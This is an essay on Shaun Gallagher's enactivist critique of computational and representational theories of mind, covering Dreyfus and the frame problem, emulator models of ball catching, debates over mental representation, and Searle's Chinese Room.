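# Shaun Gallagher's Enactivist Critique of Computational and Representational Theories of Mind

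## Dreyfus's critique of AI and Gallagher's enactivism

Shaun Gallagher (born 1948) is an American philosopher at the University of Memphis who writes about the body, the self and how people understand one another. He is a leading defender of enactivism, the view that cognition consists in a living body's engagement with its physical and social environment.

The rival view is cognitivism, which holds that thinking is rule-governed computation over internal symbols or other representations. In this debate, a mental representation is an internal state that stands for something else and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Suppose a simple program stores the sentences "the milk is in the fridge" and "the fridge is in the kitchen", along with the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. When a user asks where the milk is, the program applies the rule, stores "the milk is in the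 kitchen" and prints it. Cognitivists think human thought is a far larger and more complex process of the same general kind.

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who taught at MIT and then at Berkeley, attacked this view decades before Gallagher, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* (2023), Gallagher treats Dreyfus as important both as an early critic of artificial intelligence and as the reader of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty who steered the founders of enactivism towards those two philosophers.

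### The frame problem

Dreyfus's central objection concerned relevance. Suppose a program stores facts about a household, and two people carry the fridge out to the garage. The program must now work out which of its facts still hold. The milk has moved too, but its price and the colour of the kitchen walls are the same. If nobody has plugged the fridge in again, the milk will soon be sour and more must go on the shopping list. A person sees this more or less at once and never considers the walls. The program could check every fact after every event, but the more facts it stored, the longer that would take. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of explaining how a system picks out what is relevant in a changing situation without checking everything it has stored.

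The term "frame problem" originally referred to a narrower puzzle. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, traces it to logicians in AI who wanted a formal way to describe what an action leaves unchanged. One remedy is to have the program assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies a change. This works in a small, closed world whose designer can list every kind of change in advance, but elsewhere it fails at the first event the designer did not foresee.

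Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls that Marvin Minsky, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts to be enough to give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought storage was not the problem, since a bigger memory only gives the program more to search. Minsky then suggested grouping facts into "frames", each of which describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter there. But the program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can use the party frame. If it uses another frame to do this, it needs a way to select that frame, and so on without end.

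Rules have the same problem. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Dreyfus imagines a program analysing a picture. The program can identify two dots as eyes only if it has already recognised a face. To find the face, it must separate hair and outline from shadows and highlights, which it can do only within a wider scene where faces are likely, such as a living room, and it must recognise that scene too. Rules of thumb that narrow the search do not help, because the program must first select the one that suits the occasion. Wheeler thinks it does not help to point out that real people take short cuts and never consider everything. Short cuts will discard important facts along with trivial ones unless they respect relevance, which presupposes the ability that needed explaining.

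However, the regress starts only if every act of recognition applies a stored rule or description, which Dreyfus's own account of skill denies.

### Skill without representations

Skilled coping is Dreyfus's term for fluent practical activity that needs no deliberation or rules. In his classroom example, people who know the room ignore the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks, but they attend to the marks on the blackboard. When the room gets too warm, they feel drawn to open the windows. They take for granted that writing on the board, even writing "open windows", does nothing to the windows, and they do so without looking this up as a stored fact.

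On the account of learning that Dreyfus takes from Merleau-Ponty, experience changes how situations look to the learner. Some situations call for one clear response. When a situation does not, or when the response turns out badly, the learner comes to distinguish cases that used to seem alike, and each narrower case then calls for a more fitting response. This process repeats for as long as the person keeps learning. For instance, long-time residents' knowledge of their city lies in how its streets look to them, and they need no inner map.

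Dreyfus describes a skilled person as moving towards a better grip on the situation and feeling any departure from it as a tension to relieve. The person does not need to know beforehand what the best position would be. To the objection that people mostly feel no such tension, Dreyfus answers with the example of a radio beacon that signals a pilot only when the plane strays off course. The beacon still guides the pilot when it is silent. He concludes that skilled action at its best involves no mental representations, either of the goal or of the world. People do represent things when they stop to solve a problem, but Dreyfus thinks this comes later and depends on skilled coping.

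This shows that skilled people do not *experience* themselves consulting representations, but it is incomplete as an argument about brains, because a cognitivist can accept it and place the representations in processes that nobody notices. Dreyfus tried to fill this gap with the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they learned smells. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and this success strengthens connections in its olfactory bulb. When the rabbit later sniffs the same kind of smell, the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern of activity, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern reflects what the smell means to the animal, such as food, more than the smell's chemistry. Learning a new smell also changes the patterns for all the others, so Freeman denied that the bulb holds fixed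 representations.

Dreyfus admitted that a harder case remained. A person betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and record, but an allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner may decide the race, and an experienced bettor can see that it matters. Since almost anything may be relevant to anything else, this ability looks like magic. Dreyfus thought that Freeman's model, in which other learned patterns continue to influence the current one, explained how it is possible, but his account expresses a hope more than it explains the ability. Wheeler accepts much of Dreyfus's diagnosis but calls his positive proposal incomplete until someone shows how a machine could have the properties it describes.

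### Why Heideggerian AI fell short

By 2007 several researchers had tried to build systems in the spirit of Heidegger, who held that people deal with things primarily by using them and only secondarily by contemplating them. Dreyfus argued that none had succeeded. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that continually checked their sensors and had no internal model of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing, so they never had to deal with changes in what was relevant. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which characters kick blocks of ice at one another. Pengi treats a block as something to kick rather than as an object with properties, which Dreyfus thought close to Heidegger. But a rule fixed each response, and the programmers had decided in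 advance everything that could be relevant.

Wheeler had proposed action-oriented representations, which are minimal and encode the world only as possibilities for the current action. Dreyfus replied that a system with a stock of these must still select the ones relevant now, which is the frame problem again. Wheeler answered that acting fluently within one context may involve such representations, but that moving between open-ended contexts depends on continuous mutual influence among many parts, which representational explanation does not fit. The two therefore disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both explained the hardest part of the problem by processes that do not involve representations.

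Dreyfus believed in Freeman's model, but even there he saw a large obstacle. What matters to people depends on their needs, size, ways of moving, pleasures and pains, and culture. A program would need a model of a body very much like a human one before things could matter to it as they do to people. Dreyfus thought such a model had no chance of ever existing.

### The frame problem after language models

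Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have since changed the practical side of the question. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether 13 of them could judge relevance. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are true at once, such as that mimosa is in bloom in the park, a shopping mall is handing out ice cream, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts bear on the route, then replan when the path by the café closes and the visitor asks to go on to a museum by train. Over five trials each, several of the commercial models scored consistently high, while results among the small open models varied. The test is easier than Dreyfus's example in one respect, because it provides a short list of candidate facts, whereas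 Dreyfus's bettor has to notice the goldenrod unprompted.

The older, narrower version of the frame problem still causes errors. *ProRAC* (2025) describes a method in which a language model works through a series of actions, updating its description of the world after each one. The models sometimes failed to update objects that an action had affected. They also missed indirect effects (moving a fridge moves the milk inside it) and preconditions (the doorway must be wide enough for the fridge). Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both papers, so these errors are probably rarer now. For language-based tasks, the frame problem is no longer a barrier in principle, but it still leads to mistakes, especially when many objects affect one another.

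This leaves Dreyfus partly right. Language models don't look up frames, so their success doesn't answer his regress argument, which was aimed at programs that do. His demand for a modelled human body is harder to defend, because systems without one now sort the relevant from the irrelevant well enough to be useful in many everyday situations. A defender of Dreyfus can reply, correctly, that nothing in the city matters to the model, which has no need to reach the library. But this reply replaces a prediction about what machines will be able to do with a claim about how to interpret what they do.

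### Gallagher's enactivism

In a 2024 interview, *The Enactive Mind in the midst of Other People, Institutions, and Technology*, Gallagher says that the many varieties of enactivism share action as their central concept and take brain, body and environment together as the unit of explanation. On this view, perception is for action. People see things as affordances, which are the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with a particular body and skills. A staircase, for example, affords climbing to somebody who can walk but not to somebody in a wheelchair.

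Coupling, a continuous mutual influence between two systems such as a body and its surroundings, links the three parts. When a perceiver turns their head, everything in view shifts in a regular way. The perceiver anticipates this shift, and what comes into view guides the next movement. Gallagher adds that mood, hunger, pain and tiredness also shape perception and movement. Even when a cup is within reach, how a person perceives and moves depends partly on whether they have the energy or inclination to reach for it. The brain is one part of this larger system, and it helps the whole organism adjust to its surroundings rather than building a model of them.

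It is unclear how much of the mind this account covers. In passages that Zaborowski highlights in a 2018 review of *Enactivist Interventions*, Gallagher says that action shapes "most" cognitive processes, and Zaborowski reasonably asks what the rest are. Gallagher also concedes that both camps can cite the same experiments and interpret them differently. He says that talk of attunement and affordances seems more fitting if one takes brain, body and environment as the unit of explanation and holds that biology makes a significant difference. The choice of unit is thus partly a starting assumption, and a cognitivist who starts elsewhere has made no obvious mistake. Doyon notes in his review of the same book that Gallagher considers the possibility that enactivism is more a philosophy of nature than a scientific research programme.

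Enactivism is easy to confuse with the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, because both hold that the mind extends beyond the skull. Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has a poor memory and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what biological memory does for other people. Their principle is that if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it also counts as cognitive outside it. This thesis rests on functionalism, the doctrine that a part belongs to a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In principle, a notebook, an implant, a piece of brain and a body can all stand in for one another. In his review of *Enactivist Interventions*, Grush writes that the extended mind theorist treats the body as one more thing that can carry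 out the functions of a mind, while Gallagher holds that no explanation of cognition can leave out the body's organic details. Gallagher calls the contribution of bodily processes "irreducible and irreplaceable".

Dreyfus called the extended mind "contrived, trivial, and irrelevant", because Otto's notebook is still full of representations and only their location has changed. Gallagher rejects the functionalism and the inner representations but keeps the idea that tools and institutions can form part of thinking. He extends this idea to the legal system, whose contracts and procedures let people solve problems that they could not otherwise pose.

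### Where the two men differ

Gallagher adopts Dreyfus's position on representation and draws on many of the same sources. Both cite Merleau-Ponty for the claim that the body deals with its world without using representations. Gallagher adds his own arguments against the minimal representations that Clark, Wheeler and others proposed to explain the control of movement.

Dreyfus and Gallagher disagree about reflection. Dreyfus holds that attending to one's own performance disrupts it, at least in the short run, even if it helps a learner over time. In his view, people coping at their best are "not minds at all but one with the world", and thinking starts when this absorption ends. Gallagher counts reflective thinking and deliberation as forms of skilful know-how, usually tied to what the body is doing at the time. Doyon reports that in the last chapter of *Enactivist Interventions* (2017),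 Gallagher treats concepts and thoughts as affordances too, each offering a path that a thinker can follow or decline. The publisher's description of the book extends "skilled coping" to reflection, imagining and even mathematics, activities that Dreyfus had contrasted with it. Gallagher's earlier essay *The practice of thinking* (2016) takes a middle position, as its subtitle, "Between Dreyfus and McDowell", indicates. John McDowell had argued against Dreyfus that concepts are already at work in skilled action.

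Gallagher cites relevant evidence from the psychologist Alfred Yarbus, who asked people looking at a painting to judge the ages of the figures, guess what they had been doing, or remember their clothes. Each task produced a different pattern of eye movements. A deliberate question thus affected movements that nobody consciously controls, which is evidence against the view that thought and coping alternate. The result does not count against Dreyfus's narrower claim, because Yarbus's viewers were attending to the painting and not to their own eyes.

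The other difference between Dreyfus and Gallagher is the role they give to other people. In the 2007 paper Dreyfus deliberately keeps to the kind of significance that humans share with animals. He lists culture among the things a machine would need, and his wider work gives shared practices a large place, but the learning he describes in the paper involves only one body and its surroundings. Gallagher holds that any account of perception, memory and action should include interaction with others. Infants follow another person's gaze at two months, and between nine and twelve months they begin to share attention to objects and to grasp what people are doing with them. He argues that people learn which objects matter largely through others. Applied to Dreyfus's classroom, this means that a child learns from a teacher's pointing to attend to the marks on the blackboard rather than those on the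 desk.

Gallagher goes further and claims that people perceive one another's intentions directly. His example is a driver who slows down on seeing somebody at the kerb looking restlessly left and right. In Gallagher's view, pressing the brake is already part of experiencing that person as about to cross, and the driver doesn't first infer hidden desires. Grush objects that the perception may be direct only as far as the driver is aware, since unnoticed brain processes could still draw on an implicit theory of what pedestrians want. Gallagher therefore also needs an argument about those processes, and his most detailed attempt at one concerns bodily movement.

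## Does catching a ball require an internal representation?

Catching a ball is a good test case because it is quick and skilled and takes little thought. The catcher moves a hand into the ball's path and shapes the fingers to receive it, with many small corrections on the way. These corrections are subpersonal: they happen in the brain or body, and the catcher does not perform or notice them as corrections. The dispute is about whether these subpersonal processes involve a model of the ball. Nobody in the debate thinks that the catcher consciously consults one.

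### The emulator

Feedback from the limbs arrives too slowly to control a fast movement by itself. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andy Clark and Rick Grush, gives a minimum delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds before the brain can use this feedback. Yet people reaching for something make corrections within the first 70 milliseconds. Clark and Grush explain this by proposing an emulator, a brain circuit that estimates the state of the body or world before sensory feedback arrives.

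Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes how such a circuit would work. When the brain sends a command to the arm, it also sends a copy to the emulator. Experience has tuned the emulator to how the arm responds to commands, so it can estimate the hand's new position straight away. The brain uses this estimate to adjust the movement. When feedback arrives, the emulator compares it with the estimate and corrects the estimate by some fraction of the difference.

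Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the emulator estimates that the hand has risen 10 cm and the senses then register 12 cm. If the correction weight is 0.25, the new estimate is

10 + 0.25 × (12 − 10) = 10.5 cm.

The next estimate starts from 10.5 cm, and the cycle repeats until the ball arrives. The weight given to feedback depends on how reliable it is compared with the prediction. It should be lower if the catcher's hands are numb with cold, and higher if somebody bumps the catcher's arm, because the prediction is then of little use. With a weight of 1, the circuit would adopt the sensed 12 cm, and with a weight of 0 it would ignore the senses.

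Grush cites an experiment in which Daniel Wolpert and colleagues had people move a hand they could not see and then judge where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had gone. Their error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer movements. We would expect this pattern if the brain first relies on uncorrected predictions, whose errors add up, and then begins to correct them with feedback. Neither prediction nor feedback alone could account for it. The result is good evidence that the brain combines the two, but it does not show what kind of circuit does so. Grush notes that a large table of past commands and their results could do the same job as a working model of the arm.

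The emulator could also run without any movement. If the brain blocks the commands from reaching the muscles and sets the correction weight to zero, the circuit produces a series of estimates for a catch that is not happening. Grush thinks this is how people imagine moving.

### Six marks of a representation

Gallagher accepts that movement involves anticipation, and he has accepted that an emulator may help to control it, but he denies that any of this is representation. Gallagher (2008), in *Are minimal representations still representations?*, argued that the pared-down kinds of representation other philosophers had proposed do not apply to action. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, restates the case using six classic marks of a mental representation, adapted from the philosopher Mark Rowlands.

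| Mark | What it means | Gallagher's view of the catcher's adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | It is an image, symbol or pattern of brain activity | They include movements of the hand |
| Lasting | It is a discrete thing that one can identify | They belong to a changing process spread over brain, body and surroundings |
| Has content | It is about something other than itself | They are directed at the ball, but only an observer can treat them as information about it |
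| Needs interpretation | Its meaning depends on how the subject processes it | One part of the system affects another without interpreting it |
| Passive | A situation calls it up | They anticipate what comes next and help to shape the action |
| Decouplable | It can operate when the thing it stands for is absent | They stop being part of the catch once they lose contact with it |

Gallagher leaves open whether a representation needs all six marks, and some matter more than others. The fifth matters little, because he acknowledges that many theorists regard representations as active. The first is a reason not to call a finger movement a representation, but it doesn't rule out an emulator, which would be inside the brain. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last mark, decouplability.

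Gallagher argues that anticipation cannot be separated from the action it serves. To anticipate where the hand is about to be, the motor system needs the current command, recent feedback from the limbs and sight of the ball. The anticipation comes just before the next feedback and just after the last. In a review of Rowlands's book *Body Language*, Gallagher (2007) adds that an emulator cut off from all this would no longer be controlling a movement. It might contribute to a memory or an imagined catch, which may well involve representation, but he thinks this shows nothing about what the circuit does during a real catch. Clark and Grush had already conceded part of this in their 1999 paper, where they wrote that the states of a basic motor emulator are "not fully decouplable from ongoing environmental input".

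Gallagher instead explains the catch by the coupling between catcher and ball. As the catcher watches the ball, posture and movement vary continuously with its path, and each movement changes what the catcher sees and feels next. The hand comes to fit the ball, and an observer could work out the ball's size from the hand's shape, but Gallagher denies that the catcher's own system uses that shape as information. The 2007 review makes a similar point with an example adapted from the philosopher John Haugeland. Someone riding from Aix to Ghent could memorise directions or follow road signs, but a rider who has made the trip many times can rely on the horse and on the landscape, which helps guide the trip without representing anything.

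On this view the word "representation" merely "stands in for an explanation". Once scientists have described how the ball, eyes, nerves and limbs affect one another, calling part of the process a representation adds nothing. *Computational Thinkers* replies with the example of simple computer models of reaching, in which the activity of one unit varies with the angle of the elbow. If researchers know that the unit stands for this angle, they can explain why it connects to the other units as it does. They can also see what quite different circuits would have in common if they did the same job, and they have a reason to ask which other circuits need the information. This is a good reply by Gallagher's own standard, because his 2008 paper recommends being pragmatic about the concept, and a pragmatist has a reason to keep it if it helps researchers explain and discover things.

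### Rowlands on getting it wrong

Rowlands thinks some bodily movements are themselves representational. His examples include the positioning of a catcher's fingers and a pianist's finger movements during a fast piece. The person intends to catch the ball or play the piece but does not separately intend each adjustment. Rowlands says these movements carry information about the ball or the keys, have the function of tracking them, and can go wrong.

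He also thinks they are decouplable, because they can be wrong and no one can reasonably require more decoupling than that. If a cricketer's fingers point up when they should point down, they have failed to track the ball and so are decoupled from what they were supposed to represent. The failed movement is still part of the same action because the cricketer is still trying to make the catch.

Gallagher replies that decoupling is different from error. People can have good reason to imagine an action that they should not perform and never will. Their thought is detached from action, but it does not misrepresent anything. He is right, and Rowlands's reply fails as an account of decouplability.

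Rowlands, however, argues in *Representing Without Representations* that a problem of representation would remain even if philosophers gave up representations altogether. The problem is to explain how anything a creature thinks or does can be correct or incorrect. Gallagher answers that a living body has goals, and its coupling with the world succeeds or fails relative to those goals. This explains why a dropped catch is a failure. It less clearly explains why the catcher's fingers went up, since the natural explanation is that the catcher's visual system placed the ball higher than it was.

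Gallagher's treatment of error in the 2007 review has the same difficulty. A mountain looks climbable from a distance, but the climber finds out on the way up that it is not. Gallagher says that nothing misrepresented the mountain. In his view, it offered a possibility for action relative to the climber's skills, distance and viewpoint, and this possibility disappeared as the climber got closer. But the climber set out because it seemed possible to climb the mountain after reaching it, and that was never possible.

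Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, later concluded that whether cognition requires representations is probably a spurious question, and that trying to settle it has no practical or theoretical use. That conclusion is too strong for ball catching, because experiments can test the emulator hypothesis's predictions.

### Wheeler's robots

A catcher's action-oriented representation, in Wheeler's sense, might amount to "reach up and to the left" and include nothing about what a ball is. In *Minimal Representing*, Wheeler (2008) admits that these states are not passive and denies that they must be decouplable. He claims that they have three of the other marks of representation, because most of them are in the brain, some of them persist, and they belong to systems whose parts communicate.

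To show that they can last, he describes Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built around 1990. Toto finds its way by sonar and compass. If it keeps detecting something close on its right while its compass bearing stays the same, it stores this pattern as a landmark, a "right wall". The landmark consists entirely of what the robot sensed while moving. Toto links these landmarks into a network, which it later uses to find routes. Each route is a sequence of past, present and expected experiences.

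The other robot, which Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues modelled on the vision of flies, supports the claim about communicating parts. Gallagher had suggested that a system must take information offline if one part is to interpret what another supplies. Wheeler points out that the fly robot has parts that perform distinct sub-tasks and pass results to one another, all while the robot is steering. Gallagher's suggestion is therefore mistaken.

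Gallagher also argues that bodily action depends on continuous reciprocal causation. In such a system, each part simultaneously influences and is influenced by many others, and its contribution can change radically from moment to moment. Two people dancing without a leader are a rough example, because neither one's steps can be explained separately from the other's. Wheeler agrees that representational explanation fails where this kind of causation is widespread, because if no part has a stable role, we can't identify one part as carrying a message and another as using it. But he sees no reason to think that all real-time action works like this, and he doubts that such causation could by itself explain how a creature responds to what is relevant.

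Wheeler is right that this is an empirical question, and Gallagher does not show that the processes behind a catch are so entangled. But the robots show only that a machine can navigate with action-oriented representations, not whether people use them to catch a ball. Because Wheeler no longer requires representations to be decouplable, he also has to explain why the fly robot's internal states represent obstacles rather than merely respond to them. Toto is the better example because it can use its network to plan a route through places away from its current location, which makes its representations decouplable.

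### The ship's chart

Grush defends decouplability. Gallagher had asked why a mechanism that may represent things when it runs offline must also represent them during action. Grush answers with the example of the chart in a ship's navigation room. The navigators estimate the ship's current position from its last estimated position, speed and rudder angle, then correct the estimate using bearings on landmarks or stars, just as the emulator corrects its estimate of the hand. The captain steers by the chart, and the crew can also use it to plan a voyage. Grush asks whether anyone doubts that the chart is a representation while the ship is under way.

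This succeeds against Gallagher's main argument, because what he says about the emulator is also true of the chart. Each new position on it depends on the last one and on the latest commands, and the chart would soon be useless for steering if nobody corrected it. But in fog the navigators can keep plotting the ship's position without seeing any landmarks, and their plot may be wrong. So a representation can depend on regular contact with the thing it represents and still work through gaps in that contact.

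There is some evidence that the brain bridges gaps like this. Grush cites a study in which people balanced a pole while experimenters sometimes briefly cut off visual feedback. The results suggested that the brain was combining predictions with sensory signals much as an emulator would. He also suggests that emulators may explain phantom limbs. Some people who have lost an arm can still feel it move when they try to move it. If an emulator produces this feeling, it is estimating the position of an arm that no longer exists.

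An enactivist could object that the chart is a representation only because the crew can read it, whereas nobody reads the emulator. This objection draws on the fourth mark, interpretation, and is better than the one about decoupling. But if the ship had an autopilot that stored its estimated position as a number and steered by it, the number would stand for the ship's position, and could be wrong, even though nobody read it. The emulator's estimate likewise stands for how far the hand has risen. If the estimate is 10.5 cm and the hand has risen 11 cm, it is off by half a centimetre. This is enough for a mental representation in the sense at issue here.

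If human brains contain emulators of the kind Grush describes, people use representations when they catch a ball. It doesn't follow that catching *requires* representations, since some other creature or machine might catch a ball through coupling with its environment alone.

### Seeing edges

A similar dispute arises about perception. The edge of a table produces a sudden change in the light that reaches the eye, and Gallagher denies that the visual system has to infer the edge from this change, because evolution or experience can wire it to respond to such changes directly. Grush replies that evolution may have wired it to make that inference. In any case, he thinks the important question is whether the system works back from the light to its cause, and it might construct a representation of the edge without inferring anything. This reply is fair, but it does not show that the visual system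 constructs one. Predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and responds to its errors, extends the emulator's method to the whole mind. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the predictive mind*, uses Dreyfus's frame problem to criticize this theory. The theory relies on Bayesian inference, which weighs hypotheses against evidence, but something must first come up with relevant hypotheses. When Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and suspects a snake, the hard part is thinking of a snake. Defenders of the theory reply that evolution and experience supply the brain's starting assumptions, and that the brain gives more weight to more reliable signals. Reynolds suspects that this only redescribes the ability to come up with relevant hypotheses, and he thinks bodily skills and habits do much to narrow the options. His objection is a serious one to the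 claim that prediction explains all of cognition, but a weak one to the emulator, which only has to estimate a few quantities, such as the position of a hand.

### Rats that seem to plan

In *Intentions and Representations*, Gallagher (2024) clarifies which representations he rejects by distinguishing those that thinking produces from those that are part of the mechanism of thinking. If someone decides to go to the bank tomorrow and writes this in a diary, both the decision and the diary entry are products of thinking. Enactivists can accept such products, and Gallagher allows that these products may influence later thought and action. Enactivists object to the claim that subpersonal representations are part of the mechanism that produced the decision.

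He illustrates this with a story the philosopher Kathy Wilkes used. An advertisement tells drivers that their cars contain a secret fuel-saving device and offers to explain how to activate it for $29.95. Buyers receive a list of tips, such as avoiding sudden starts and disconnecting the air conditioner. The tips do save fuel, but there is no device. Gallagher says an enactivist would not ask for a refund, because good driving habits are enough. The story shows that a system can do something without a special part for it. Whether the brain works this way is a question for neuroscience, and Gallagher ends his paper with a finding that suggests it may not.

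The finding concerns place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In 2013 Pfeiffer and Foster published recordings from rats in an open arena. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* describes how the rats alternated between searching at random and going to a spot where they had recently learned to expect a reward. The spot changed every day, and most trips to it began from a new starting point, so the rats could not simply repeat a familiar route. Gallagher quotes a summary of the results by the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski. The rats paused before setting off, and during the pause their place cells produced bursts of activity lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds, at 140 to 200 cycles per second. The researchers decoded these bursts and found that the cells tended to fire in an order that traced a path from the rat's current position to the reward.

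Miłkowski concludes that the cells represent the journey ahead. Gallagher expects enactivists to reject this, but he treats the issue as unresolved. Elsewhere in the paper he asks whether such patterns merely vary with something in the environment. If so, the content would lie in the researchers' interpretation and not in the animal.

More recent evidence makes that harder to maintain. For *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues trained nine rats to run along a straight track with ten water wells. Three wells were goals at a time, and the middle goal changed between blocks of trials. In the three seconds before the rats set off, the place-cell sequences shifted towards the new middle goal, even though the rats were waiting in the same place as before. Silencing a region of the thalamus that carries information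 about goals weakened this shift but did not affect the cells' coding of position. The rats' current surroundings cannot explain the shift, because only the goal had changed.

It is still uncertain how much the rats depend on these sequences. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even without a working hippocampus. The sequences may matter more when the goal keeps moving, as it did in the other two experiments.

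These sequences still have the feature that Gallagher said the catch lacked, because they trace a path to a reward that is somewhere else. He could call them products of the rat's deliberation. But if a sequence also helps to guide the run that follows, it is part of the mechanism of that run, and Gallagher can no longer use the distinction between products and mechanism to exclude representations from the brain's mechanisms.

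## Would a robot body give a program understanding?

Even if human brains contain representations, it does not follow that a computer can understand anything by manipulating symbols. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. One well-known reply is that the program needs a body. As an enactivist, Gallagher also thinks a body matters, but for reasons this reply leaves out.

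### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank's team at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a visit to a restaurant, and claimed that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle answered with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes along with the main objections to it. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an instruction book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes in the book, follows the instructions and pushes back other symbols, which are good answers. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

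Searle argues that no program could make every system that runs it understand Chinese. He could run any such program by hand and still not understand Chinese, and a computer would do only what he does, which is manipulate symbols according to their shapes.

The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the philosopher David Cole pointed out that if somebody asked him in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the answer would not be about Searle's breakfast. Perhaps running the program creates a second mind, which understands Chinese although Searle does not. Searle's thought experiment does not rule this out, so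 it does not prove that no program could produce understanding.

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They say that people know what hamburgers are because they have seen, cooked and eaten them. They argue that if engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, it could learn what words mean much as a child does.

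Searle thought a robot body would not give a program understanding. Suppose a ticker tape in the corner of the room prints strings of digits, and the book now has instructions for these too. The digits come from a video camera, but Searle doesn't know that. He has more symbols to process and still doesn't know what any of them mean.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man reading a tape is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world. Another kind might work, although Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. An example from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, which Gallagher discusses in his 2023 book, shows how hard it is to say what a robot's symbols represent, if anything. A robot collects Coke cans. When it sees one, it stores two numbers, for how far ahead the can is and how far to the right. It drives until both numbers are zero and then scoops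 up the can. The numbers might represent the can, the spot on the floor where it stands, or the robot's position relative to it. They might also represent nothing and simply control the wheels. Gallagher leans towards this last answer and would describe the robot as physically engaged with the can.

The numbers a robot uses for its distance from a can of soda may be wrong, just as a ship's autopilot may have the wrong position for the ship. This is a good reason to think the numbers represent the distance. But the robot can represent that distance without understanding what a drink is. Sensors and wheels may therefore give a machine's symbols some content while leaving it far from understanding.

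### The background

In *The key to the Chinese Room*, Gallagher (2009) accepts Searle's conclusion that rules for manipulating symbols can never by themselves produce meaning. He adds that Searle and his opponents pose the puzzle in the same terms, starting with physical processes and rules for symbols and then asking whether these can produce meaning.

Gallagher (2012), in *Social cognition, the Chinese Room, and the robot replies*, argues more broadly that philosophers have conceived of the mind in a way that stops them recognising certain solutions even when they come close to them. He discusses versions of the frame problem in debates about AI and about how people understand one another. He argues that three problems have the same solution, the background, which consists of the bodily skills and shared practices that make particular thoughts and utterances intelligible. He thinks people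 miss this solution because they pose the problems along "internalist" lines, as if whatever explains understanding had to be inside the head.

When a customer in a restaurant says, "A hamburger, please," the waiter doesn't bring it frozen or post it to the customer's home, although the words rule out neither. The waiter knows how restaurants work and has probably never put most of this knowledge into words. Searle wrote a good deal about the background, and he held that the literal meaning of a sentence does not by itself determine what would satisfy it. But he still thought of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness.

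Gallagher's diagnosis explains an odd feature of the debate. The robot reply adds something new to the room, and Searle then asks whether the man inside understands Chinese yet. But ordering food and sharing meals can't be passed into the room on paper. If understanding the word "hamburger" consists partly in being able to do such things with other people, we should not look for that understanding in the man and his papers.

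Searle could reply that if engineers gave the robot these skills, he could run whatever program produced them by hand without understanding anything. Someone who agrees with Gallagher might deny, as Dreyfus did, that any program could produce the skills, but this is a risky prediction. It is safer to say that his not understanding is irrelevant, because any understanding would belong to the whole robot as it deals with people and things. This second reply is compatible with the claim that symbols alone are not enough, since a robot that gets on well in a restaurant is doing more than manipulating symbols. It is also close to the claim that the whole room understands, except that the system is larger. If this second reply is right, the Chinese Room no longer gives us a reason to deny that such a robot understands.

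### How people understand one another

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how we understand other people. Theory theorists think we apply an everyday theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Simulation theorists think we use our own minds as a model, by imagining that we have another person's beliefs and desires, noticing what we would then decide, and attributing that decision to the other person.

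Gallagher's driver brakes for a restless pedestrian at the kerb. Theory theorists say the driver relies on a rule such as "people who look both ways at a kerb usually want to cross". According to simulation theory, the driver imagines standing there and looking around, notices a wish to cross, and attributes it to the pedestrian. Gallagher defends interaction theory, according to which the driver sees the pedestrian's intention directly.

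Gallagher (2008), in *Understanding Others*, argues that people mostly deal with one another directly and rely heavily on their surroundings to understand one another. He says defenders of both older theories wrongly assume that minds are hidden behind behaviour and that people usually observe others without interacting with them. If someone near a locked door reaches for a set of keys, we can tell what they intend from the door and the keys just as well as we could by guessing at their mental states. Gallagher admits that people sometimes hide their feelings and that perception can mislead. He claims only that in most everyday encounters we perceive enough to understand one another.

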